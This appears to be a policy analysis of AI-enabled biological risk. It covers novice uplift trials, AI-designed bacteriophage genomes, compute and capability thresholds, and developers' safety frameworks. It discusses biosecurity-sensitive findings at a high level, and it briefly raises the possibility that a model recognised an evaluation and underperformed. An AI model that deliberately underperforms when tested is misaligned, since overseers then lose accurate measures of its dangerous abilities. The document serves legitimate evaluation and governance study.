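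There is also no agreed value of *p*. Suppose one expert puts it at 0.1% and another at 20%. At 0.1%, the light rule is best and the strict rule loses 0.98 more; at 20%, the strict rule is best and the light rule loses 3.20 more. The provisional rule loses at most 0.56 more than the best rule in either case. This is a reason to prefer it even if the experts don't agree, and it fits Collingridge's advice to allow for wrong forecasts. This reasoning still depends on the rule being well aimed and the true value of *p* lying between the two estimates.

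Finally, adding up losses hides who bears them. Researchers, small developers and patients waiting for treatments bear most of *C*, while a pandemic could harm people in every country. A developer who expected to bear only 1% of *D* but all of *C* would want a strict rule only if *p* were above 83%. An official whom the public would blame for a pandemic but rarely for a delayed vaccine has the opposite bias. If she counted only a tenth of *C*, she would want a strict rule at any *p* above 0.5%. Either could present this preference as a judgment about the evidence. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that governments can misuse precaution to protect domestic industries.

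### The quantities in dispute

Supporters of waiting, of immediate standards and of staged standards could all accept this algebra and still disagree about the numbers. They disagree about *p*, where most of the evidence comes from trials of chatbots and tests of biological models. They also disagree about *D*, which is harder to study because it includes events that have never happened. Supporters of waiting usually think *C* is larger than others admit. Evidence on *C* includes the costs that existing rules have imposed on researchers and small developers.

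They disagree just as much about revision. Those who fear lock-in believe that *kS* is high, while those who point to open releases argue that *kL* is close to or above *D*. Supporters of stages think that good design can keep both low. The histories of the rules for genetic engineering and for DNA synthesis screening show how revision has gone in practice.

The last two disagreements are about knowledge. The first is whether research will reveal the danger soon enough to justify waiting, and whether it can do so without wide release of the models. The second is how well a rule written today can identify the dangerous models, which determines what share of *D* the rule leaves in place and what share of *C* it imposes.

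## What trials and tests show about AI and biological risk

The best evidence on whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which tested whether people could do the laboratory work themselves. RAND and OpenAI had found no statistically significant uplift in early 2024, but they had tested only written plans and answers.

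### Novices in the laboratory

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and laboratories use it to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

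Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five people with the internet only (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that when so few people succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result noticeably.

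Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of participants to finish with the internet and 40.4% with language models. Far fewer did, so the trial could easily miss a real effect. If language models doubled the odds of completing the sequence, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 36% of the time. A standard calculation suggests that the trial would need more than 600 participants to raise that chance to 80%.

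More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. In the language model group, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. However, that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, and it is one of several that Hong and colleagues made, so it could be a chance finding.

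They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The language model group was ahead on 21 of them, even in tasks it did not finish more often than the other group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who never starts a task fails all of its steps. Still, Esvelt and colleagues wanted partial credit to capture this kind of progress.

### How to read an estimate of 1.4

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best guess for those with a language model is about 28%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

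The data are therefore compatible with chatbots lowering a novice's chances of success in the laboratory, making no difference, or more than doubling them. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that chatbots help at all. Under the same model, a fivefold or tenfold uplift on a typical task is very unlikely, at least for beginners using chatbots from mid-2025. A government has less reason to fear an uplift that large from those chatbots, but if it would act on a doubling, it still doesn't know whether to act.

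The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. They therefore expected the risk of an outbreak to rise much less than the success rate in the laboratory. These are opinions, and such forecasts have a mixed record. Experts and experienced forecasters who had not seen the results predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group would complete the core sequence. But when they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together, so even an imprecise trial may reduce disagreement about *p*.

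Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one project from start to finish. A real attacker would face more obstacles, but might also have more than eight weeks, more training and a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Large gains at the computer

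Language models made a much bigger difference in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard problems from eight collections of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without language models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

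Language models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the increase.

One of the collections was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with language models, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. The novices with language models beat the experts on three of the four collections for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

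Language models did not help participants on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the language model group 53.4%. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed a language model's main advantage, which is finding information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

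The study has other weaknesses. Ten people supplied the written answers, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Some participants had tested language models before, which an ordinary novice would not have done. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with language models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. That is worrying, but it does not measure how often the safeguards worked, because a participant whose questions never triggered one would have had no difficulty to report.

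### Why both studies can be right

The two studies measured different things. Someone answering a test question is told what the problem is, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the chatbot, judge the reply and then carry out the advice by hand. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may convey techniques such as keeping samples sterile better than text does.

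Novices are also bad at recognising wrong answers. When assisted participants in the computer study said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A mistake that loses one mark in a test can ruin days of work in a laboratory.

The gap between test and trial results widens when a procedure has several tasks, because a person must complete all of them. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks, and so a 6.4% chance of completing all three. If a chatbot raises the chance to 60% on only one task, the chance of completing all three rises to 9.6%. In a group of 77, that is two or three more people, too few for the trial to detect, although a test of that one task would show a clear gain.

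### Wrong advice or missing skill

Some readers took Hong and colleagues' result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. If those readers were right, better chatbots would not help novices much. Others thought that the models of 2025 had not been good enough.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND tried to answer the question by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans focus on DNA assembly in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method at a desk before assembling anything in the laboratory.

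In the original count, 60 people in the language model group requested materials for this task, 56 of them requested the correct ones, and 12 produced the right result. The notebooks showed that many of the other 44 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original count had made it look as if all 44 knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

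Choosing the DNA required no manual skill, so a lack of tacit knowledge cannot explain the failures at that step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the original trial, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

If all 60 had received correct advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right DNA may also have been the more careful workers. Manual skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The analysis therefore weakens the claim that tacit knowledge was the only barrier, but it doesn't show that tacit knowledge was a small barrier.

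Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. That is plausible, but they tested the new models' advice and did not watch novices act on it. The errors of 2025 were an accidental safeguard, and governments cannot rely on them to last because developers have strong commercial reasons to remove them.

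### Viruses that infect bacteria

Evidence on biological AI models comes mostly from what expert teams can make with them. In the most striking case so far, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in *Science* in August 2026 that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the Evo models generated thousands of candidates, from which the researchers selected nearly 300. They built 285 of these, and 16 produced viruses that could reproduce and kill *E. coli* bacteria. Some of the 16 outcompeted phiX174, a natural virus of the same kind. A mixture of them also killed bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174. Such mixtures could one day help treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

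The work shows that a genetic model can design a whole working virus, whereas earlier models had designed single proteins. About one design in 18 worked. At that rate, finding a working design requires a skilled team with a good laboratory, but the effort is worthwhile.

The blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, disputes how novel the viruses are. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) argues that because the researchers had further trained the model on close relatives of phiX174, it produced variations on a virus it had effectively memorized, much as a language model might rewrite a poem after training on many copies of it. This would make the result less impressive as invention, but a variation on a known virus could still be dangerous. The blogger would like researchers to stop this kind of work while it remains harmless.

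The study did not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* notes that the training data excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. The phiX174 virus is also unusually well understood, and a working design kills bacteria in a dish, so researchers can check hundreds of designs quickly and safely. Tests in a dish cannot measure how well a virus would spread from person to person. The success rate of one in 18 therefore does not indicate how often a design for a human virus would work.

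*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, as of September 2026, no published study had taken a novel human pathogen from AI design to laboratory confirmation. According to the review, the barriers between design and physical production are getting lower, partly because some systems now combine AI design with automated construction and testing of proteins. The lack of a published case is weak evidence that it can't be done, because responsible scientists would not attempt it and anyone who succeeded would have good reason not to publish.

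General-purpose models may also make the specialised ones easier to use, as Sandbrink feared in 2023. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents based on language models could handle initial interactions with biological tools. They think this could reduce the expertise needed to use the tools. Getting a useful design from a tool takes much more than starting it, and they recommend testing whether agents can also carry out designs.

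### Why a high score does not mean a high risk

Active Site's trial is good evidence against reading benchmark scores as a measure of danger. The organisers selected the models partly for their results on published tests of virology, laboratory protocols and DNA assembly, but the models gave novices wrong advice about assembling DNA.

One explanation is that benchmarks are tidier than laboratories. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI says that tests built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, and introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. Another new benchmark has agents choose the next experiment in 20 real research projects. In *LabBench* (2026), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon report that the best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier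 experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge. Ordinary test questions often contain such a hint. The benchmark is small, each agent attempted each task only once, and the company that built it published the results.

There is also no test score at which a model clearly becomes dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that the latest language models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. But those experts can run a virology laboratory, which the test does not measure. Companies have considered such scores when adding safeguards, which is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown that a model scoring 60% gives a novice twice as much practical help as one scoring 30%.

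A trial with inexperienced users may also err in the other direction, by understating what the same model could do for somebody else. In the computer study, language models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49% and the novices using them scored 25%. The novices evidently did not get as much from the models as they could have. People who learn to ask better questions may gain more, and trained biologists, whom neither trial studied, can more easily spot a wrong answer.

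### Results that age and results that stay secret

Trials with human participants are slow. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and helped to set up Active Site's trial, says the trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. The models changed during the trial. The language model group gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week. Hong and colleagues published the results about six months after the final session. By the time Rodriguez and colleagues explained the result in November 2026, the models were more than a year old.

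METR expects future trials to go faster now that researchers know how to run them. But requiring a new laboratory trial before every release would still either delay most releases by months or produce results about an earlier model.

A finding that a model gives novices substantial help stays useful longer than a finding that it gives little or none. If one model helps substantially, later and better models without safeguards will probably help at least as much. A finding of little or no help applies only to the models in the trial, so a standard could set an expiry date only for findings of that kind.

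Some results are never published. A detailed account of which questions a model answered well could guide an attacker to the most useful model or show which step a model makes easier. Zhang and colleagues therefore published only overall results and left out anything instructive. They published these because they thought that withholding the finding would hide a growing risk from the people who have to manage it. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of experts in virology, biosecurity and national security to assess the risks of publication before releasing their paper.

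Secrecy also protects the tests, because a published question soon loses its value. A few participants in the computer study found questions from two of the collections online, and developers may train models on published questions, deliberately or not.

When records are withheld, outsiders cannot check the work. A second team recounted the workable plans in Active Site's trial and found 29 instead of 56, which changed the meaning of the trial. The recount was possible only because the team could read the notebooks and conversations. If the original researchers had kept those records to themselves, policymakers might still believe that nearly everyone had received good advice.

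A trusted laboratory could hold such material and let vetted reviewers examine it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Such a lab could keep test questions secret while comparing models from different companies. Its independence would need protection, however, because companies whose models it might have to judge provide up to two-thirds of its money.

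### What could go into a standard now

The evidence supports common methods of measurement much better than it supports limits.

| Measure | State of the evidence | What a standard could require now |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of uplift trials | Good examples exist, and known mistakes have misled readers | A comparison group, blind scoring, partial credit, and full records for vetted reviewers |
| Tests of knowledge and troubleshooting | Repeatable, but with no proven link to harm | The same secure questions for every model, with results reported and no pass mark |
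| Tests of AI agents on laboratory decisions | New and still small | Trial use, with frequent revision |
| Amount of uplift in the laboratory | One large trial, with a wide interval | Publication of the estimate and its interval, but no numerical limit |
| Ability of biological models to design dangerous agents | No safe direct test | A report on training data and on results with harmless substitutes, but no certificate of safety |

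The rules for running a trial are the most mature because they do not depend on how dangerous AI is. Researchers should report which model versions they used, whether the models' safeguards were on, and how large an effect the trial could have detected.

A test of knowledge could safely serve as an inexpensive first filter. If a new model scores no higher than an older one already studied in a laboratory trial, its developer might reasonably postpone another trial. If it scores much higher, somebody should study what people can do with it. An imperfect link between scores and real danger does less damage when people use scores only to choose what to study next than when they use scores alone to decide whether a company can release a model.

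A numerical limit on uplift would not work at present because trial results are too imprecise. If a law restricted any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of success, Active Site's estimate of 1.42 would be below the limit, but its uncertainty interval would extend well above it. The developer and its critics could both cite the trial in their favor. Larger trials would narrow the interval, but a government would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

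Biological models are the furthest from having a usable limit. The bacteriophage researchers had to build 285 genomes to learn that 16 worked, and nobody can responsibly repeat that experiment with viruses that infect people. Tests on harmless viruses are the obvious substitute. Before a standard relies on these tests, researchers need to find out whether a model's success with one family of harmless viruses predicts its success with another.

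## Rules written for AI models: compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Nobody has a usable danger limit for biological AI models, but governments and companies have had to decide which models their rules cover. They have tried two kinds of rule. A *compute threshold* applies once a model's training has used more than a stated number of calculations, or FLOP. These are easy to count but may have little to do with biological danger. A *capability threshold* applies once someone judges that a model can do a stated dangerous thing. Such abilities matter directly but are hard to measure.

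### Why the White House counted calculations

The White House order of October 2023 set two reporting lines: 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and 10²⁶ for all others. A developer can estimate its total before training begins, so the government could decide who had to report before a dangerous model existed. For many models a common rule of thumb is enough:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

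Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of data it is trained on. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That matches the estimate in Epoch AI's early 2024 survey, *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. People could establish that the model exceeded the compute threshold without testing it or agreeing on how dangerous it was.

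Total training compute is a good guide to a chatbot's ability. Biological models are trained with much less, and xTrimoPGLM-100B used only about as much as GPT-3, a language model released three years earlier. A single threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed every biological model.

The order treated both thresholds as temporary. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions to replace them and to update those conditions regularly, but it set no deadline for the replacement.

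### What the biological line covered and missed

In early 2024, Epoch AI found one model above the compute threshold for biological models, xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of the threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had built xTrimoPGLM-100B, so a US reporting requirement probably could not apply to them. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues cite two later models that exceeded the threshold, ESM3 and Evo 2. Both teams had released versions trained without certain viral sequences, so the rule covered some of the most careful developers.

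It was also unclear what "primarily" biological meant. Halstead counted Galactica, a language model trained partly on protein and gene databases, among the models above the threshold. Epoch AI thought the model was probably exempt, because biological data made up less than half of its training data.

That reading leaves a large gap, because a developer could train a model on every known protein and still not have to report it. Epoch AI points out that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is typically trained on about ten trillion tokens. The public databases hold roughly seven billion protein sequences. If an average protein has 300 amino acids and each counts as one token, the sequences total about two trillion tokens, a fifth of the model's training data. The model would therefore not be primarily biological, and its training compute would be below 10²⁶ FLOP.

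Small models were a bigger problem for compute thresholds, and later evidence supports Halstead's doubt that computation is a good guide to their risk. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, concludes that computation is probably not the main constraint on what these models can do, and may matter even less for misuse. Progress seems to depend more on enough good data. The survey has compute estimates for only a small subset of the models, partly because their designs vary so much, so their compute is also harder to check than that of chatbots.

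A compute threshold would also tend to cover general protein generators long before it covered narrow tools for studying dangerous traits. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models, which generate new sequences, use about ten times as much computation as the leading specialised models, which predict particular properties of a protein. A model that predicts how easily a virus spreads would be one of the specialised models.

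About one in five models in the 2026 survey were adapted from an existing model. ESM-2, the most popular starting point, was below the compute threshold. Training it further on a small set of data about dangerous viruses would add so little computation that the result would still be below the threshold.

The order required only reports, so it put little burden on the developer of a harmless enzyme model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The rule was mainly too weak, since the government learned little from it about the models most likely to matter. The incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, which ended both the reporting duty and the instruction to update the thresholds. The fear of lock-in was misplaced here, because a president can abolish such an order as easily as correct it.

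### Biological models under the EU AI Act

The European Union also sets thresholds by counting the calculations used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The American rules also use the 10²³ figure, but for a different purpose.

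| Line | Models it applies to | What follows | Specialised biological models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 10²³ FLOP (revoked) | Trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | A handful |
| US order, 10²⁶ FLOP (revoked) | All others | Reports to the government | None |
| EU guidelines, 10²³ FLOP | Able to generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, with exemptions for some open-source models | Apparently none, because of the language test |
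| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose models | Safety evaluations, risk mitigation and notice to the Commission, for open models too | None known, since the largest used about 10²⁴ |

Whether specialised biological models fall under the general-purpose rules depends mostly on what "language" means. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that the guidelines appear to exclude these models, but that the Commission could include them without changing the Act. ESM3-large, for example, used about 10²⁴ FLOP and generates protein sequences. The guidelines do not limit "language" to human language, so the Commission could declare that proteins count. It could also rely on a paragraph that, as an exception, includes any model that performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

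Both arguments are strained. The Commission describes language as "text or audio", which most readers would not take to include amino acids. ESM3-large can work with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, but Halstead observed that even versatile biological tools do far fewer things than a chatbot. The exception would also not cover narrow models that do one hazardous task well. Under the current guidelines, specialised biological models are probably outside the rules unless the Commission decides otherwise in a particular case, although a chatbot with the abilities of a biological model would be covered.

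Even if Hopkins won the argument, little would change at first. ESM3-large used a tenth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, so it would face only the basic duties, from which open-source models may be exempt. Stricter duties would apply only if the Commission separately designated it as a systemic risk. Hopkins notes that the Act's scientific panel can consider whether a model works with biological sequences when it advises on designation. She still wants general guidance, because decisions about one model at a time could be inconsistent and the Commission might not learn of a dangerous model.

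The Act's other main route is also unlikely to cover protein models. It classifies a system as high-risk by its intended use, and no developer intends a protein model for weapons.

The same threshold may be starting to cover too many language models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026 that dozens of models would soon cross 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure based on the technology of 2023. Experts and governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold without new legislation (ITM, 2025). If the number stays fixed, it can become more burdensome for ordinary chatbots every year while still missing every specialised biological model.

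### How developers define a dangerous ability

AI companies have mostly based their own rules on capability. A company describes a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises particular safeguards if the model has it. For the leading language models, the safeguards are usually filters that check requests and answers, or limits on who may use the model.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions used by three companies. All three definitions cover chemical as well as biological weapons.

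| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | CB-2: significantly helps stronger groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without a human |
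| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | None published |

In Anthropic's policy, CB-1 is *non-novel* weapons production and CB-2 is *novel* weapons production. These correspond roughly to Sandbrink's two concerns, that more people could cause serious harm and that the maximum possible harm could increase.

The lower thresholds are similar, but small differences in wording can change whether a model meets them. Suppose that 5% of novices would succeed at some task with the tools of 2021, 10% with chatbots already on the market, and 11% with a new model. The new model more than doubles the success rate since 2021 but adds almost nothing to what people can already do with existing chatbots. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is stricter and stops an industry from raising the risk in many small steps, each of which looks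 harmless beside the last. But it can require safeguards on a model whose removal from the market would barely reduce the danger.

Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, so a model with the same ability might cross the threshold if anyone could download it but stay below if only vetted users had access. In November 2025 the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. By then OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High, and Anthropic was applying CB-1 to its leading models. Outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini was less capable in biology or Google DeepMind had set a higher threshold.

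Precise definitions also have problems. According to Pannu and colleagues, an early Anthropic threshold was a 25% gain in accuracy on a set of advanced questions, compared with using Google alone. Anyone with the questions could have checked the result, but the company did not publish them. A test of knowledge is also a poor guide to success in a laboratory. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 specifies no tests in advance and calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing catastrophe. This lets the company use better evidence as it appears but gives outsiders nothing definite to check.

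### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025, as a precaution, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in July, also as a precaution. When it released GPT-5 the following month, it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

In effect, both companies reversed the burden of proof in their own definitions, which matters most when measurements are poor. Read literally, the definitions require no safeguards after an uninformative test, so a developer gains from testing badly. The precautionary rule requires safeguards in that case, so a developer that wants to avoid them has to produce better evidence.

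Anthropic's trials show how poor the measurements were. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 raised scores for laboratory protocols 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just below the twofold threshold Anthropic had set beforehand. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful and made more serious errors. The trials were small and the results had no uncertainty intervals, so these differences between models may not be real. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and performed worse because of it.

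Precaution at the lower threshold errs on the strict side and can last indefinitely. Anthropic kept the CB-1 safeguards for its later models while admitting that it was hard to be confident whether any of them met the definition. A company that cannot prove a model safe this year is unlikely to find it easier next year, when its models are more capable. The burden on the public depends on how many legitimate biology questions the filters refuse. But these safeguards are easy to reverse, because a company can loosen a filter on its own servers in a day.

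The companies have been less cautious about the upper thresholds. In the documents for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic called ruling out CB-2 "less clear" but did not declare the threshold crossed. In April 2026, while assessing Claude Opus 4.7, it conceded that, on a literal reading of the threshold, many existing models already gave "significant help" to people working on novel weapons. It argued that this reading did not reflect the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the wording. It continued to apply CB-1 to Opus 4.7 and stated that the model did not pass CB-2.

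Anthropic may be right that its wording was too broad. A model that saves an expert team an afternoon of reading is helpful without making a pandemic more likely. But the company that wrote the threshold also decides what it means, after seeing the results and while it has a product to sell. An independent evaluator could reach the same conclusion with more credibility.

### Self-set rules can loosen

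Companies can also change the promises attached to a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy also removed the category of cyberattacks, which earlier versions had listed without a definite threshold.

The removal soon affected what Anthropic was required to do. In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk and applied the safeguards its policy required. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten, but no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy required the company to respond.

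OpenAI has moved its biological thresholds too. Pannu and colleagues quote an older version of its policy, in which enabling anyone to create a known threat counted as Critical, the top level. The April 2025 version puts a similar ability, helping novices to create known threats, under High. Whether such a change weakens the policy depends on the safeguards that each level requires, so someone who compared only the labels could easily misread the trend.

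In the earlier decision model, rules that a company sets for itself are easy to tighten or loosen, because nobody outside the company has to agree to the change. That is an advantage when the company learns that a test was useless, and a serious weakness when a competitor is about to release a better model. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act increasingly require large developers to have such frameworks. This makes it harder to abandon a policy altogether, but does not by itself determine where the thresholds are set.

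### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues want a shared minimum that any company may exceed, together with a shared way of measuring it. Their starting point is expected harm. For each way an attack might happen, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with and without the model, added up over all kinds of attack. This total is then multiplied by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1, access for vetted users counts as less, and open weights can count as more because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The same ability can therefore be acceptable in one kind of release but not another.

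For biology, none of the three quantities is based on observation. There have been almost no sophisticated attacks to count, nobody has measured the chance of completing a whole attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check the estimates against outcomes.

Anterola and colleagues nevertheless break the chance of success into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. Two of the stages, obtaining materials and delivery, allow alternative routes, and counting only one route would make an attack look much harder than it is. If each of three independent routes had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 27%. Experts disagree about how far the routes can substitute for one another.

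Nobody can yet apply the threshold described for biology. A model would cross it if, at the 90th percentile of simulations, it multiplied the estimated chance of a successful attack by more than a level fixed in advance, such as 2. The gains would have to come at the stages where physical work or practical skill now stops most people. Gains in finding information would not be enough, because models already do very well at that and further improvement may hardly change the overall chance of success.

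Active Site's estimate of 1.42 shows how much the choice of percentile matters. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile is about 2.1. A rule based on the best estimate would not restrict those chatbots, but a rule based on the 90th percentile would. A trial four times as large with the same estimate would lower the 90th percentile to about 1.75, and the restriction would no longer apply. Fixing the percentile beforehand would settle which end of the interval the rule uses and give developers a reason to pay for larger trials. This example only illustrates the rule, because the trial measured ordinary laboratory tasks.

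The minimum standard proposed by Anterola and colleagues needs a test that covers the whole chain, that several organisations have validated, and that the best models have not already mastered. They found none for biology. Their proposal addresses mass-casualty attacks, whereas SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The proposed minimum would therefore be weaker than the statute for smaller attacks, which they accept because the companies' own thresholds concern much larger ones. When the proposal was published in July 2026, its biological part was a research plan, and no company could have complied with it.

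### Which abilities to look for

Pannu and colleagues address the earlier step of deciding what to test for. They recommend testing for abilities, such as making a virus spread more easily, whatever the pathogen. Testing against a list of named pathogens could give false assurance, because a model might help create something that isn't on the list. Such lists are still clear and easy to follow, and they work well for controlling access to physical samples.

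Their own list adapts categories that scientists and US officials had already developed for risky laboratory research. It prioritizes abilities that could help cause pandemics in people, animals or plants over those involving toxins and diseases that do not spread, because the harm from these is more limited. This keeps the burden on ordinary biology low but deliberately leaves weaker protection against smaller attacks. When the paper appeared in 2025, only one of its examples had been fully demonstrated in practice.

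The paper calls for governments to set thresholds in advance and link each one to a safeguard, but it does not specify how much of any ability is too much or how to test a design without making something dangerous. The US government had asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use a harmless substitute. The developers of Evo 2 adapted an existing benchmark that runs entirely on computers.

More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, have signed a voluntary commitment to test for safety and security concerns before release. But only 2.5% of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those were leading language models, which leaves about a dozen others. Many of the models without a documented assessment are probably harmless and don't need one, but their developers have no agreed way to find out because there is no common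 definition.

### Official guidance on biological misuse

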